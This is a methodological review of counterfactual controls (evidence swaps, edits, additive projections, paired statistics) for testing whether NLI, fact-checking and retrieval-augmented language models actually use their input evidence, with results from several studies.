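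They fine-tuned twelve language models on each of several text datasets. RTE, MultiNLI (MNLI) and WANLI are NLI datasets. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in PAWS, whether two sentences do. In SQuAD2.0 and NewsQA, it answers a question from a passage or reports that the passage has no answer. The table compares the test results with the best baseline for one channel.

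| Dataset | Most common label | Best one-channel baseline | Predictions that changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MNLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |
| NewsQA | 28.8% | 96.8% | 98.9–99.7% |

On MNLI, the models often kept their prediction even when the premise came from an unrelated example. Eleven of the twelve models changed 64% to 82% of their predictions. The other, a small version of T5, changed the fewest, but it had hardly learned to use the premise. Its accuracy with both sentences was only 60.9%, less than five points higher than that of the same kind of model given only the hypothesis.

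A model's score depends partly on which items enter its test, since models differ in which items they give non-default labels. To check how much this mattered, Elazar and colleagues repeated the NLI comparison using the same items for every model. The MNLI scores fell by about four points, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The PAWS results show that a weak single-sentence baseline doesn't guarantee that models use both sentences. One sentence alone was almost useless for predicting the label, yet one version of RoBERTa kept its prediction for about a fifth of the swapped pairs.

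The test also revealed a trend that accuracy alone would not have shown. With no worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 classified MNLI pairs with 53.7% accuracy and changed 92.9% of its non-neutral predictions after a swap. With three worked examples of each label, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed only 62.0% of its non-neutral predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the dataset. The worked examples could also have changed which items it called non-neutral, in which case the 92.9% and 62.0% describe different sets of items.

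Elazar and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about pictures, swapping first one input and then the other. One of the models, BLIP, changed 65.1% of its answers when given another picture and 89.6% when given another question. By their own measure, these figures indicate more attention to the question, although they write that the models are more attentive to the images. Some unchanged answers were correct, since the answer to a yes-or-no question can be "no" for both pictures.

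### What the question-only scores measured

The reading-comprehension results look like the best demonstration that a model can use the passage even when a question-only baseline scores well. A question-only model reached 98.5% on SQuAD2.0, but the full-input models nearly always changed their answers when the passage changed. Elazar and colleagues draw this contrast themselves.

However, the 98.5% does not measure what a model can achieve from the question alone, because this kind of model selects its answer from a passage and has to be given one. According to the paper's appendix, the question-only models received a random passage from another example, with the correct answer inserted at a random place. They had to find a phrase that fitted the question in a text about something else. That is easier than ordinary reading comprehension, where the passage contains many plausible answers,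 and it explains how the baseline could beat the 89.6% that the same model scored with the real passage.

The baseline therefore measures how well a model can spot a planted answer. It gives little information about how predictable the answers are from the questions, so the reading-comprehension datasets aren't a clear example of strong artifacts that models didn't use.

The high attentiveness scores are also less impressive for these datasets because a model that copies its answer from the passage can hardly repeat that answer when the new passage doesn't contain it. Its prediction has to change, whether it correctly predicts that the question has no answer or picks another phrase at random. In NLI, by contrast, every label remains available after a swap, so the model can always repeat its old one.

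### Checking the assumed label

The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test counts an unchanged non-default prediction as a failure. This is fair only if the default label is correct for the new pair. Elazar and colleagues checked this by hand on 50 swapped pairs from each dataset, and it held for all 50 pairs in six datasets, for 98% in SQuAD2.0 and NewsQA, and for 96% and 92% in the two picture datasets.

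On SNLI it held for only 70%, and they dropped the dataset. SNLI's premises are photo captions, many of them about a man, a woman or some children. In one swapped pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person with a hat and a big bag walking over rough ground. SNLI's annotators assumed where possible that both sentences were about the same person, which makes this pair a contradiction, so a model that answers "contradiction" before and after the swap may be reading both premises correctly.

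With 50 pairs, the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, but even at about 83%, too many unchanged predictions would be correct. The check takes perhaps an hour and is worth repeating for any new dataset, especially one whose texts come from a narrow range of subjects.

### Shao's audit

Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, scores the swap against the original labels, so no one has to know the correct label for the new pairs. The audit combines two numbers:

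ΔEvi = accuracy with own evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

MPDS = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

Metadata here means facts about an item, such as the type of question or the form of its answer. The metadata predictor gives each item the most common label among items with the same metadata. An MPDS (Metadata Prior Dominance Score) of 1 means this predictor does as well as the full system.

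Shao points out a weakness in the ratio. It equals 1 whether both accuracies are 50% or both are 80%, and a common label can inflate it even if the metadata add nothing. Subtracting the share of the most common label from both accuracies corrects for this, but the corrected ratio becomes unstable when the full system's accuracy is barely above that share.

MPDS and ΔEvi can disagree. Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia passages. ΔEvi was exactly zero on this version, so the evidence made no difference to accuracy. Yet MPDS was a moderate 0.643, and only 0.03 after the correction, which might reassure someone looking for shortcuts. A metadata check can therefore miss the problem. How often this happens in practice is unknown, since Shao constructed this case on purpose and found no natural dataset like it.

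For the existing datasets, Shao trained several kinds of model and averaged over eight shuffles:

| Dataset | ΔEvi with word counts and logistic regression | ΔEvi with transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, reconstructed | Near zero | 0.002 or less |

The transformers were BERT and similar models. The results varied little between shuffles, but Shao still recommends at least 20 for a serious audit.

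Shuffling the premises in SNLI lowered BERT's score by 37 points but did not lower the weak model's score. The weak model adds up a separate weight for each word, so it cannot represent that "sleeping" contradicts some premises and not others. Because it cannot combine the premise with the hypothesis, the premise is almost useless to it, even in training. Its near-zero ΔEvi correctly describes the model but is a false negative about whether the dataset's labels depend on the premises. Shao's rule is to rerun every near-zero result with a stronger model before drawing a conclusion.

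On FEVER, even the weak model lost 13 points. Because it can only add up word weights, the passages must contain words that predict the label without the claim. The transformers lost much more, and Shao uses FEVER as a positive control.

This result is less informative than its size suggests, because the model abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 claims in each of the eight shuffles. Its accuracy with shuffled evidence was therefore close to the share of "not enough information" claims in the sample, as the formula predicts for a model that falls back on the default label. Abstaining is correct here, but a model could do it by detecting that the passage is on another topic. Training on FEVER may even encourage this, because researchers often pair its "not enough information" claims with randomly sampled sentences. The result does not show how well the model distinguishes a passage that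 supports a claim from one that refutes it.

In the reconstructed version of HotpotQA, a rule assigned one label to 578 of the 600 test questions and another to the remaining 22. A model that always gives the common label is right 96.3% of the time, and shuffling the passages doesn't change its score. A perfect model that copied its label from the passages would score 0.963² + 0.037², or about 93%, after a shuffle, so its score could drop by at most about seven points. A model given only the question scored 97.5%, which is seven more correct answers than always giving the common label. Shao treats the near-zero result as a warning about the dataset and does not claim that the evidence is irrelevant to the task.

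### The objection that swapped pairs are unrealistic

Swapped passages can force a model to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch raised the same objection to permuted features, and repeated it with Zhou in 2021.

In one of their simulations, two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have a correlation of 0.9, and only *x*₁ affects the outcome. In a plot of the two features, the training points lie along a diagonal. Permuting *x*₂ scatters the test points over the whole square, including two corners where the model had no training data. A random forest bases its predictions there on the nearest points along the diagonal, which it can reach by splitting on either feature. Its predictions in the corners therefore change with *x*₂, which makes *x*₂ look important even though it is irrelevant. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data disagree widely with one another in the corners.

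The effect also appears in real data. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the permuted feature.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the objection with examples such as retired children, and propose ways to restrict the shuffle. One method rescales each feature so that its values follow a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, and shuffles only the prediction errors. It then adds the shuffled errors back to the predictions and returns to the original scale. If the features have a particular kind of dependence (a Gaussian copula), the new rows follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

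No such formula exists for passages of text, and the objection is stronger for some datasets than for others. A deployed fact-checking model often receives irrelevant passages because search engines return them. A claim paired with an unrelated sentence about Los Angeles County is therefore an ordinary input, and it is useful to know how the model responds to it. The objection is much stronger for PAWS, whose sentence pairs were created by scrambling words, so the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. Two unrelated sentences are unlike anything in that training data, and RoBERTa's poor score on them may be a failure to extrapolate.

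The MNLI results are harder to interpret because annotators wrote every hypothesis, even the neutral ones, to go with its premise. Models trained on MNLI therefore rarely see an unrelated pair and may never learn to label one "neutral", which could explain some of the unchanged predictions. But WANLI pairs are also related, and models trained on WANLI changed nearly all their predictions.

The usual reply to the objection is to choose donor passages with the same subject, length and style as the passages they replace. Each new pair then looks like a normal example, and the model cannot reject it on topic. However, a related passage is more likely to support or refute the claim, so someone has to check more of the new labels. A donor matched on everything connected with the label may also supply the same evidence again, as the first toy world showed.

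### Exchanging evidence within one question

A good way to get a matched donor is to take it from the same question. *CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of 18 language models on cell biology. In one task, the model must decide which of two cell lines, A or B, is more sensitive to an unnamed drug. The prompt describes how each cell line responded to the drug. It also includes a reference history for each cell line, which reports how sensitive it was to other drugs.

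In the matched condition, cell lines A and B each keep their own history. In the swapped condition, they exchange histories. Both prompts contain the same histories and instructions, so the model cannot detect the swap from the topic, length or vocabulary. The test has 240 questions about 26 drugs, and the models answered each question twice, once with A first and once with B first.

On average, the models were 13.0 points more accurate with matched histories, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 24.5. The average conceals large differences between models:

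| Model | Matched histories | Swapped histories | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 35.8% | +28.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 37.2% | +26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 35.1% | +25.7 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42.4% | 58.9% | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.2% | 59.8% | −20.6 |

Llama-3.3-70B did better with the wrong histories. It clearly used them, but it seems to have read them backwards. The prompt's wording may have contributed to this mistake, because a lower value of one measure means greater sensitivity, but so does a larger percentile in the histories. Averaging Llama's negative difference with the positive ones makes the models look less dependent on the histories than they are. The share of changed answers, which was 75.1%, does not have this problem. Restoring the right histories corrected about 44% of all answers and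 made about 31% wrong.

Hunyuan-1.8B scored exactly 50% under every condition of this task. A model that always picks the same letter would get that score, because each question appears in both orders.

A history from the other cell line is misleading, not merely uninformative, so a model that relies on it will usually choose wrongly. This can explain the accuracies below 50%. It also makes the gap between the matched and swapped conditions larger than the benefit of having the histories. Compared with a prompt that had neither the histories nor the drug responses, the matched condition improved accuracy by only 6.2 points on average, and the confidence interval for that gain includes zero.

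Xia and colleagues also tried a simple rule that ignores the drug and picks the cell line with the higher average sensitivity in its history. The rule scored 64.2%. No language model scored higher when averaged the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B matched it exactly. With swapped histories, the rule would reverse every choice and score 35.8%, which is also GPT-OSS-20B's result. The models' large drops are therefore what one would expect if they only compared the two histories. The swap shows that most of them relied on the histories, but not that any of them combined the histories with the cells' responses to the drug.

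### Swapping both channels over a grid

To test whether a model uses claims and evidence in combination, one can run it on every pairing of a claim with a passage. Hessel and Lee (2020) developed this method in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* for models that classify pictures paired with text, and they suggest using it for premises and hypotheses too. *N* claims and their *N* passages form a grid of *N*² inputs. For each pairing of a claim *c* with a passage *e*, the experimenter records the score *f*(*c*, *e*) that the model gives to each label.

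The next step is to replace the model with the closest one that gives the claim a score, gives the passage a score, and adds the two. For claim *i* with its own passage, this additive projection is:

*g*(*cᵢ*, *eᵢ*) = mean of *f*(*cᵢ*, *e*) over all passages + mean of *f*(*c*, *eᵢ*) over all claims − mean of *f* over the whole grid

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller squared error over the grid. If *g* is less accurate than *f* on the original pairs, the difference must come from interactions, meaning cases where the effect of a passage depends on which claim it accompanies.

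In World 3, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Let the model's score be +1 when it answers 1 and −1 when it answers 0. For any claim, half the passages give +1 and half give −1, so the mean is 0. The same is true for any passage and for the whole grid. The projection is 0 everywhere, and accuracy falls from 100% to a coin flip. Other models from the toy worlds behave differently:

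| Model | Evidence swapped | Case swapped | Additive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the evidence (World 2) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers 1 only if both bits are 1 (World 1) | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Answers 1 if exactly one bit is 1 (World 3) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two models lose accuracy under either swap, but the projection distinguishes them. Adding two separate scores works as well as the middle-row model on the original pairs.

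Hessel and Lee first tried the method where interactions were known to matter. On artificial data whose label depends on the product of two inputs, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. On two sets of questions about pictures, designed so that neither channel would be enough alone, the accuracy of the model LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the separate channels also contributed a good deal to LXMERT's accuracy.

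Seven other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture or the popularity of a Reddit post, were not designed this way. Surprisingly, the projection did about as well as the best model on six of them. For one set of tweets, a model that could use interactions was right on 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model that could not. The projection scored 80.7%, so the better model's gain evidently came almost entirely from learning more from each channel separately. On the seventh task, the projection scored 2.4 points lower than the best model.

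The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. A test set of 2,000 claims would need four million. Where running the full grid is impractical, Hessel and Lee recommend repeated random samples of about 500 items, which still means 250,000 runs per sample. Almost all of these inputs are mismatched pairs, so the objection about unrealistic inputs also applies to them. Giles Hooker, who co-wrote that objection, had argued in 2004 for averaging over all pairings in this kind of calculation.

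A model can also need both channels and still keep the same score under the projection. There are 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, and an additive model can reproduce 14 of them, including "both must be true". The chest X-ray labels follow that rule once a model has judged each of their two conditions. But Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules for three yes-or-no inputs in each channel and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly.

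## Restricting or editing part of an input

Removing or swapping a whole passage can show that a verdict depends on the passage, but not which part of it mattered. If the verdict on the Shakira claim changes when the passage is removed, the model may have used the sentence on the refused citizenship, the singer's name, or a source rating printed above the text. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by hiding only a sentence, a name or a field. Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences a model cited, and some life-science benchmarks hide names.

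The experimenter can also edit the input to state something else, which tests whether the model changes its verdict correctly. If the edited passage states that Shakira received Canadian citizenship, the verdict should change from "refuted" to "supported". A model that switches to "not enough information" has reacted to the edit but reached the wrong verdict.

### Reducing a clinical trial to its identifier

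Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, combined both kinds of change. They asked language models whether each of 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major medical journals had succeeded. Each trial compared two groups and had a single primary endpoint, the main outcome by which the researchers judged the treatment. A trial counted as positive if it met that endpoint, and 146 of the 250 (58.4%) did.

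Windisch and colleagues gave the models the title and abstract, then the title alone, then only the DOI, a string of characters that identifies an article. For two further conditions, they reversed the reported result on the primary endpoint and changed as little else as possible. They gave the models this edited text once by itself and once with the trial's real DOI. The correct answer in both cases is the opposite of the original one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

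| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Edited title and abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Edited title and abstract, real DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The title-only scores are hard to interpret because some titles report the result. A DOI does not report it, so any success with the DOI alone must come from something else. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's and Claude's DOI-only scores runs from 57% to 69%. That range includes 58.4%, the score for always answering "positive", which might suggest that the DOI did not help them.

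But neither model always answered "positive". Their error rates imply that Gemini did so for about 43% of the trials and Claude for about 52%. By the formula for expected accuracy after a swap, random verdicts in these proportions would be right about half the time. Both models did 13 to 14 points better than that, and GPT-5.2 did 15 points better than the 52% expected from its own proportions. So the DOI helped all three models predict the outcome, even if two of them could have scored about as well by always giving the same answer.

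This does not prove that the models remembered the trials, because a DOI can also reveal the publisher, journal and year, which may be related to success. Windisch and colleagues suggest giving each trial another trial's DOI, or an invented one with the same publisher prefix and year. If the invented DOIs worked as well as the real ones, memory of individual trials would be an unlikely explanation.

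The edits show that this prior information mattered little once the abstract stated a result. Gemini scored 88% with titles alone, but when it had the edited abstracts, it gave the new correct answer 98% of the time, even though only 13 of the 250 titles had changed.

Adding the real DOI to the edited text lowered Gemini's and Claude's accuracy by one point each, a difference of two or three trials. Windisch and colleagues take this as a sign that identifiers can occasionally compete with the text. The difference is too small to establish that, especially because they ran the models at default settings without a fixed random seed.

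The edited abstracts may also have been easier than real ones. GPT-5.2 scored three points higher on them, perhaps because the new sentences stated the outcome more plainly. Claude was right on 99% of the trials that the edits had turned into failures but only 92% of those they had turned into successes, perhaps because some pessimistic wording remained elsewhere in the abstracts changed to successes.

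### Four conditions for the same question

Windisch and colleagues gave the models the right abstract, whereas a deployed system must first find its evidence. A wrong answer may then come from a bad search or from bad use of good search results. Xia separates the two by running the same questions under four matched conditions, with the same model, output format and scoring:

1. **No evidence:** the model receives only the question.
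2. **Full context:** it receives a long text in which the relevant passages appear among irrelevant ones.
3. **Retrieved evidence:** it receives the three chunks of that text that a keyword search ranks highest.
4. **Gold evidence:** it receives only the passages that the dataset marks as necessary.

Suppose a model does much better with the gold evidence than with none. If it does worse with the full context than with the gold evidence, it has trouble finding or using the relevant passages in a long text. If it does worse with the retrieved chunks, the experimenter can check whether they contain the gold passages. The search failed if those passages are missing, while the model failed to use them if they are present and the answer is still wrong.

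Xia summarises the scores as the share of the possible gain that the model recovers. With S for the score and *c* for either the full or the retrieved condition:

recovered share = (S_c − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none)

Two systems might both score 0.60 with retrieved evidence and 0.80 with gold evidence. If the first scores 0.10 without evidence, retrieved evidence gives it 71% of the gain that gold evidence does. If the second scores 0.50 without evidence, retrieved evidence gives it 33% of that gain.

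The ratio has no useful meaning if the gold evidence does not improve the score, and it is unstable if the improvement is small. For the keyword-search passages, Claude's counts of correct AVeriTeC verdicts give a ratio of (24 − 51) / (55 − 51) = −6.75. The minus sign correctly shows that the search results did harm, but the ratio's size depends on a gain of only four claims from the gold evidence.

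Xia also reports a version of the ratio that sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This version would change Claude's −6.75 to 0, the same value given to search results that made no difference, so Xia also keeps the original ratios and the plain scores. Ratios can exceed 1 because the gold passages may lack a neighbouring sentence that would have helped.

Xia tested five open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On artificial data, the models recovered less of the gain when the evidence was part of a long text than when it came in compact form. On two question sets that require several passages, they did better with the full context than with the retrieved chunks. Stronger search methods narrowed some of these gaps but did not change the overall result. A search that returns only three chunks can easily miss a passage such a question needs, so the better results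 with the full context may reflect the limits of the search more than any skill at reading long texts.

### Edits that reverse the label

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric version of FEVER, with edits to both claims and passages, to defeat claim-only models. Each of its 239 groups combines an original claim and passage with a newly written opposite of each, giving four claim-passage pairs per group, or 956 in total.

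Neither the claim nor the passage predicts the label by itself, so a model has to combine the two, as in World 3. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so the edits were mostly clear.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained BERT on FEVER six times and tested it on this set. Its average accuracy fell from 85.6% on FEVER's own development set to 55.1%, close to the 58.3% that Schuster and colleagues had reported. Other verifiers also lost accuracy, including NSMN, the leading system from a FEVER competition, which fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

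BERT's accuracy was only slightly above 50%, but 50% is the right benchmark only for complete groups of four. Schuster and colleagues reported accuracy on the generated pairs, without the originals. If these are the other three pairs in each group, a model that looks only at the claim can score below 50%. If it was right about the original pair, it will be wrong about the original claim with the new passage and right about the new claim with only one of the two passages, so it will get one of the three pairs right.

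Against a benchmark of 33%, BERT's score suggests that it used the passages much more, though still far from reliably. This might also explain why a very small version of BERT scored only 43.1% in Sanh and colleagues' tests. It may also be that some models answered "not enough information", which is never correct in this set.

Srikanth and Rudinger built 600 examples by editing only the premise, to test whether an NLI model can override the label that the hypothesis suggests. In an invented example, the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping", which usually signals a contradiction in SNLI. If the premise is edited to describe a man snoring in bed, the right label is "entailment", but a model that relies only on the hypothesis will still answer "contradiction".

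The version of RoBERTa they tested did respond to the edited premises. It had learned to use the context even though artifacts in its training data would have let it ignore the context much of the time. This is direct evidence against inferring a model's behaviour from a strong hypothesis-only baseline. It is also compatible with the poor results on symmetric FEVER, since a model can use the context in many cases and still rely on the wording of the claim in others.

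### Changing one retrieved passage

When a model receives several passages, the experimenter can change only one. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) did this with questions that require facts from more than one article. The model received five passages from a keyword search, answered the question and listed the passages it had used. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with one on a related topic that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

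| Change to one passage | Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B on 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| Replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| Duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Removing a passage shortens the prompt and replacing it does not, but the two had nearly the same effect, so the lost content explains the drop better than the shorter prompt does. Duplicating a passage lengthens the prompt without adding information, and it changed accuracy by at most three points. It also slightly changed which passages Qwen listed as its sources, so other parts of the output can change even when the answer is stable.

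Without any passages, Qwen answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Removing a single passage therefore eliminated most of the benefit of having all five. However, Jain and Vedam preferred to remove a passage that the model had cited and that the dataset marked as supporting the answer, so the results show the effect of losing the most important passage rather than a typical one.

They also chose 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages, and removed these passages separately and together. They measured the effect with F1, which here is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

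| Removed | Average loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| First supporting passage | 0.205 |
| Second supporting passage | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.493 |

The joint loss is larger than the sum of the two single losses (0.391). Jain and Vedam conclude that changing one item at a time can understate how much a model depends on its evidence, particularly when both passages are necessary.

The results for individual questions support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. For each question, Jain and Vedam also compared the joint loss with the larger of the two single losses. The average difference was only 0.046, so removing the more important passage was nearly as harmful as removing both. The more important passage must have varied between questions, which is why the averages for the first and second passage are both low.

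In seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone did not change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. For example, Qwen could identify a book series from either of two articles about it, but named a different series when both were missing. These passages were redundant, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that the model used neither.

### Moving a cue between answer options

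Redundancy causes the same problem when an input contains metadata, meaning information about the content, such as a quality score. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. In training, the correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". As in World 1, the question and the note led to the same answer, so a model could learn to answer the question, to look for the 5, or both.

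Jia and Wu then removed the notes or moved the 5 to a wrong option:

| Result | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without notes | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| Chose the wrong option marked with the 5 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same choice by a model that had trained without notes | 16% | 13% | 12% |

Moving the 5 showed that it determined nearly every answer, whereas removing the notes would have suggested that the models hardly relied on them. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "reward" followed the number just as closely, so the training effect did not depend on the word "reward". Even when told to ignore the notes, Qwen followed the misleading note 97% of the time and Gemma 100%.

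Jia and Wu also varied the cue's reliability, since a perfectly reliable cue is an extreme case. On a set of science questions, Qwen followed a misleading cue 95% of the time if the cue had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right for half of the training examples. However, a model may learn to rely on a reliable cue even if only a few training examples include it. With reliable notes on just 61 of 6,000 training questions, Qwen's accuracy under a misleading cue was 50%, compared with 67% for a model trained without notes. This comparison is rough because the two test sets differed in size.

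Training on the notes may have created only part of the effect. A version of Qwen trained only on general instructions followed misleading notes 60% of the time. Training on ordinary multiple-choice questions seems to reduce this tendency, and training with reliable notes may work partly by preserving it.

Jia and Wu turn the experiment into a general audit. The auditor lists the metadata fields that the model can see, then tests each one by removing it and by placing it on the correct option, on a wrong option, and on every option. The last condition keeps the notes in the prompt but makes them useless for choosing between options. In an earlier version of the experiment, Qwen and Llama still got 80% and 74% right under this condition, but Gemma got only 37%. Gemma had answered well without the notes, so it had the knowledge but could not use it reliably when the notes were present.

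The same approach would work for a fact-checker whose passages come with search scores or source ratings. The auditor could move a high score from a relevant passage to an irrelevant one and check whether the verdict changes as a result. Jia and Wu did not examine how common such predictive fields are in real training data.

### How edited evidence differs from real evidence

An edit may fail to change a model's verdict even when the model uses its evidence. If an experimenter edits the sentence on Shakira's citizenship but the passage still gives the original fact two lines later, keeping the verdict may be correct. The new text may also be clumsy or contradict reliable information the model already has, so the model may interpret the passage correctly and still reject it.

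Using real changes in the world avoids some of these problems. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. Versions of her Wikipedia page from before and after that date would provide two opposing passages without anyone having to invent them.

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built to find out how artificial conflicts differ from what a search engine returns. It contains 5,490 real claims paired with passages of evidence, and most of the passages came from web searches. People labelled whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. About half of the passages from automatic search were insufficient or took no clear stance. The paper compares DRUID with two artificial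 datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, which contain only passages that clearly support or refute the claim.

Hagström and colleagues counted a conflict when a passage's stance contradicted the verdict that the model gave without evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 58% of those in DRUID conflicted with the model's verdict. The 58% figure does not fit their description of conflicts as rare in retrieved data, although the overall rate in DRUID must be lower, since an insufficient passage cannot conflict with a verdict by this definition.

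They also measured whether evidence moves the model in the right direction. For each of the answers "true", "false" and "none", let P₀ be the model's probability without the evidence and P₁ its probability with it. The rescaled change is:

Δ = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises

Δ = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls

The measure averages Δ over the three answers, after reversing the sign for the two that the evidence counts against. A score of 1 means the model moved completely towards the answer the evidence supports, and −1 means it moved completely away. Suppose a refuting passage raises the probability of "false" from 0.6 to 0.9, and lowers "none" from 0.3 to 0.06 and "true" from 0.1 to 0.04. The values of Δ are 0.75, −0.8 and −0.6, so the score is (0.75 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.72.

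On the artificial datasets, Llama and an older model, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting passages much more than refuting ones, which often moved them in the wrong direction. On DRUID, refuting passages rarely had this effect, and the models followed supporting passages less strongly than on the artificial data. An experimenter who used only artificial conflicts could therefore overestimate both how well models use supporting evidence and how much they resist refutation.

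The two models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more than other refuting passages. This may be partly because DRUID includes the fact-checkers' own summaries, which can state the verdict outright, the same kind of leak that Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC. On DRUID, a passage's similarity to the claim did little to predict whether the models followed it, although Llama tended to follow long refuting passages less than short ones. Hagström and colleagues found no single property of the text that accounts for failures to use real evidence, so matching edited passages to real ones on a few properties may not make them equivalent.

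A more recent study, *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests current models on artificially edited passages. Each edit changes one statement so that the passage supports a particular wrong answer. Annotators checked whether 1,000 of the edits supported the new answer, preserved the original relation, read fluently and left no trace of the old answer. They approved 88.1% on all four criteria.

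Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, and measured how often it then switched to the wrong answer in the edited text. They gave two kinds of instruction. One told the model to treat the documents as its primary source even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let it rely on its own knowledge when the two conflicted. These are the averages for trivia questions:

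| Group | Documents come first | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models available through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 22% | 10% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37% | 25% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48% | 38% |

The instruction made a difference for every system, so an experiment with edited evidence partly measures the effect of the prompt's instructions for handling conflicts. The position of the edited statement also mattered. With documents first, the average over all 15 systems was 37% when the statement was near the end of the passage and 30% when it was in the middle.

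A low percentage is good if the user wants true answers, but not if the model's job is to judge a claim by the document cited for it. The model did not necessarily keep its original answer in the remaining cases, because Zhou and colleagues did not count hedged answers or other errors as switches.

These results differ greatly from those for the cancer trials, where the models followed the edited text at least 95% of the time. The tasks and prompts differ, but stored knowledge probably explains much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions the models could already answer, whereas the models in the trial study had little information about the outcomes without the titles and abstracts. A model that follows edits about obscure trials may not follow edits about famous people. Experimenters can check for the effect of stored knowledge by first running each case without evidence, then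 reporting the results separately for cases the model got right and wrong.

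## Reading several controls together: paired statistics and complete audits

Any control that alters a model's input produces two verdicts on each case, one before the change and one after. Comparing only overall accuracies loses information, because cases that turn wrong and cases that turn right cancel out. Counting the two kinds of case separately shows how many verdicts changed and how much of the drop could be due to chance.

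### Counting changes in both directions

In a hypothetical audit, a fact-checker labels 400 claims "supported" or "refuted". It is right on 352 (88%) with the original passages and on 232 (58%) with swapped ones.

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 216 | 136 |
| Wrong before the swap | 16 | 32 |

Let *b* be the number of claims that turn wrong (136), *c* the number that turn right (16), and *n* the total (400). Then:

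drop in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 120 / 400 = 30 points

share of verdicts changed = (*b* + *c*) / *n* = 152 / 400 = 38%

The standard error of the drop is roughly how much it would vary between samples of 400 claims. To derive it, score each claim 1 if it turns wrong, −1 if it turns right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, 0.30. The squared scores average 0.38, because squaring turns each −1 into 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.38 − 0.09 = 0.29. This gives:

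standard error = √(0.29 / 400) = 2.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so here it runs from 24.7 to 35.3 points.

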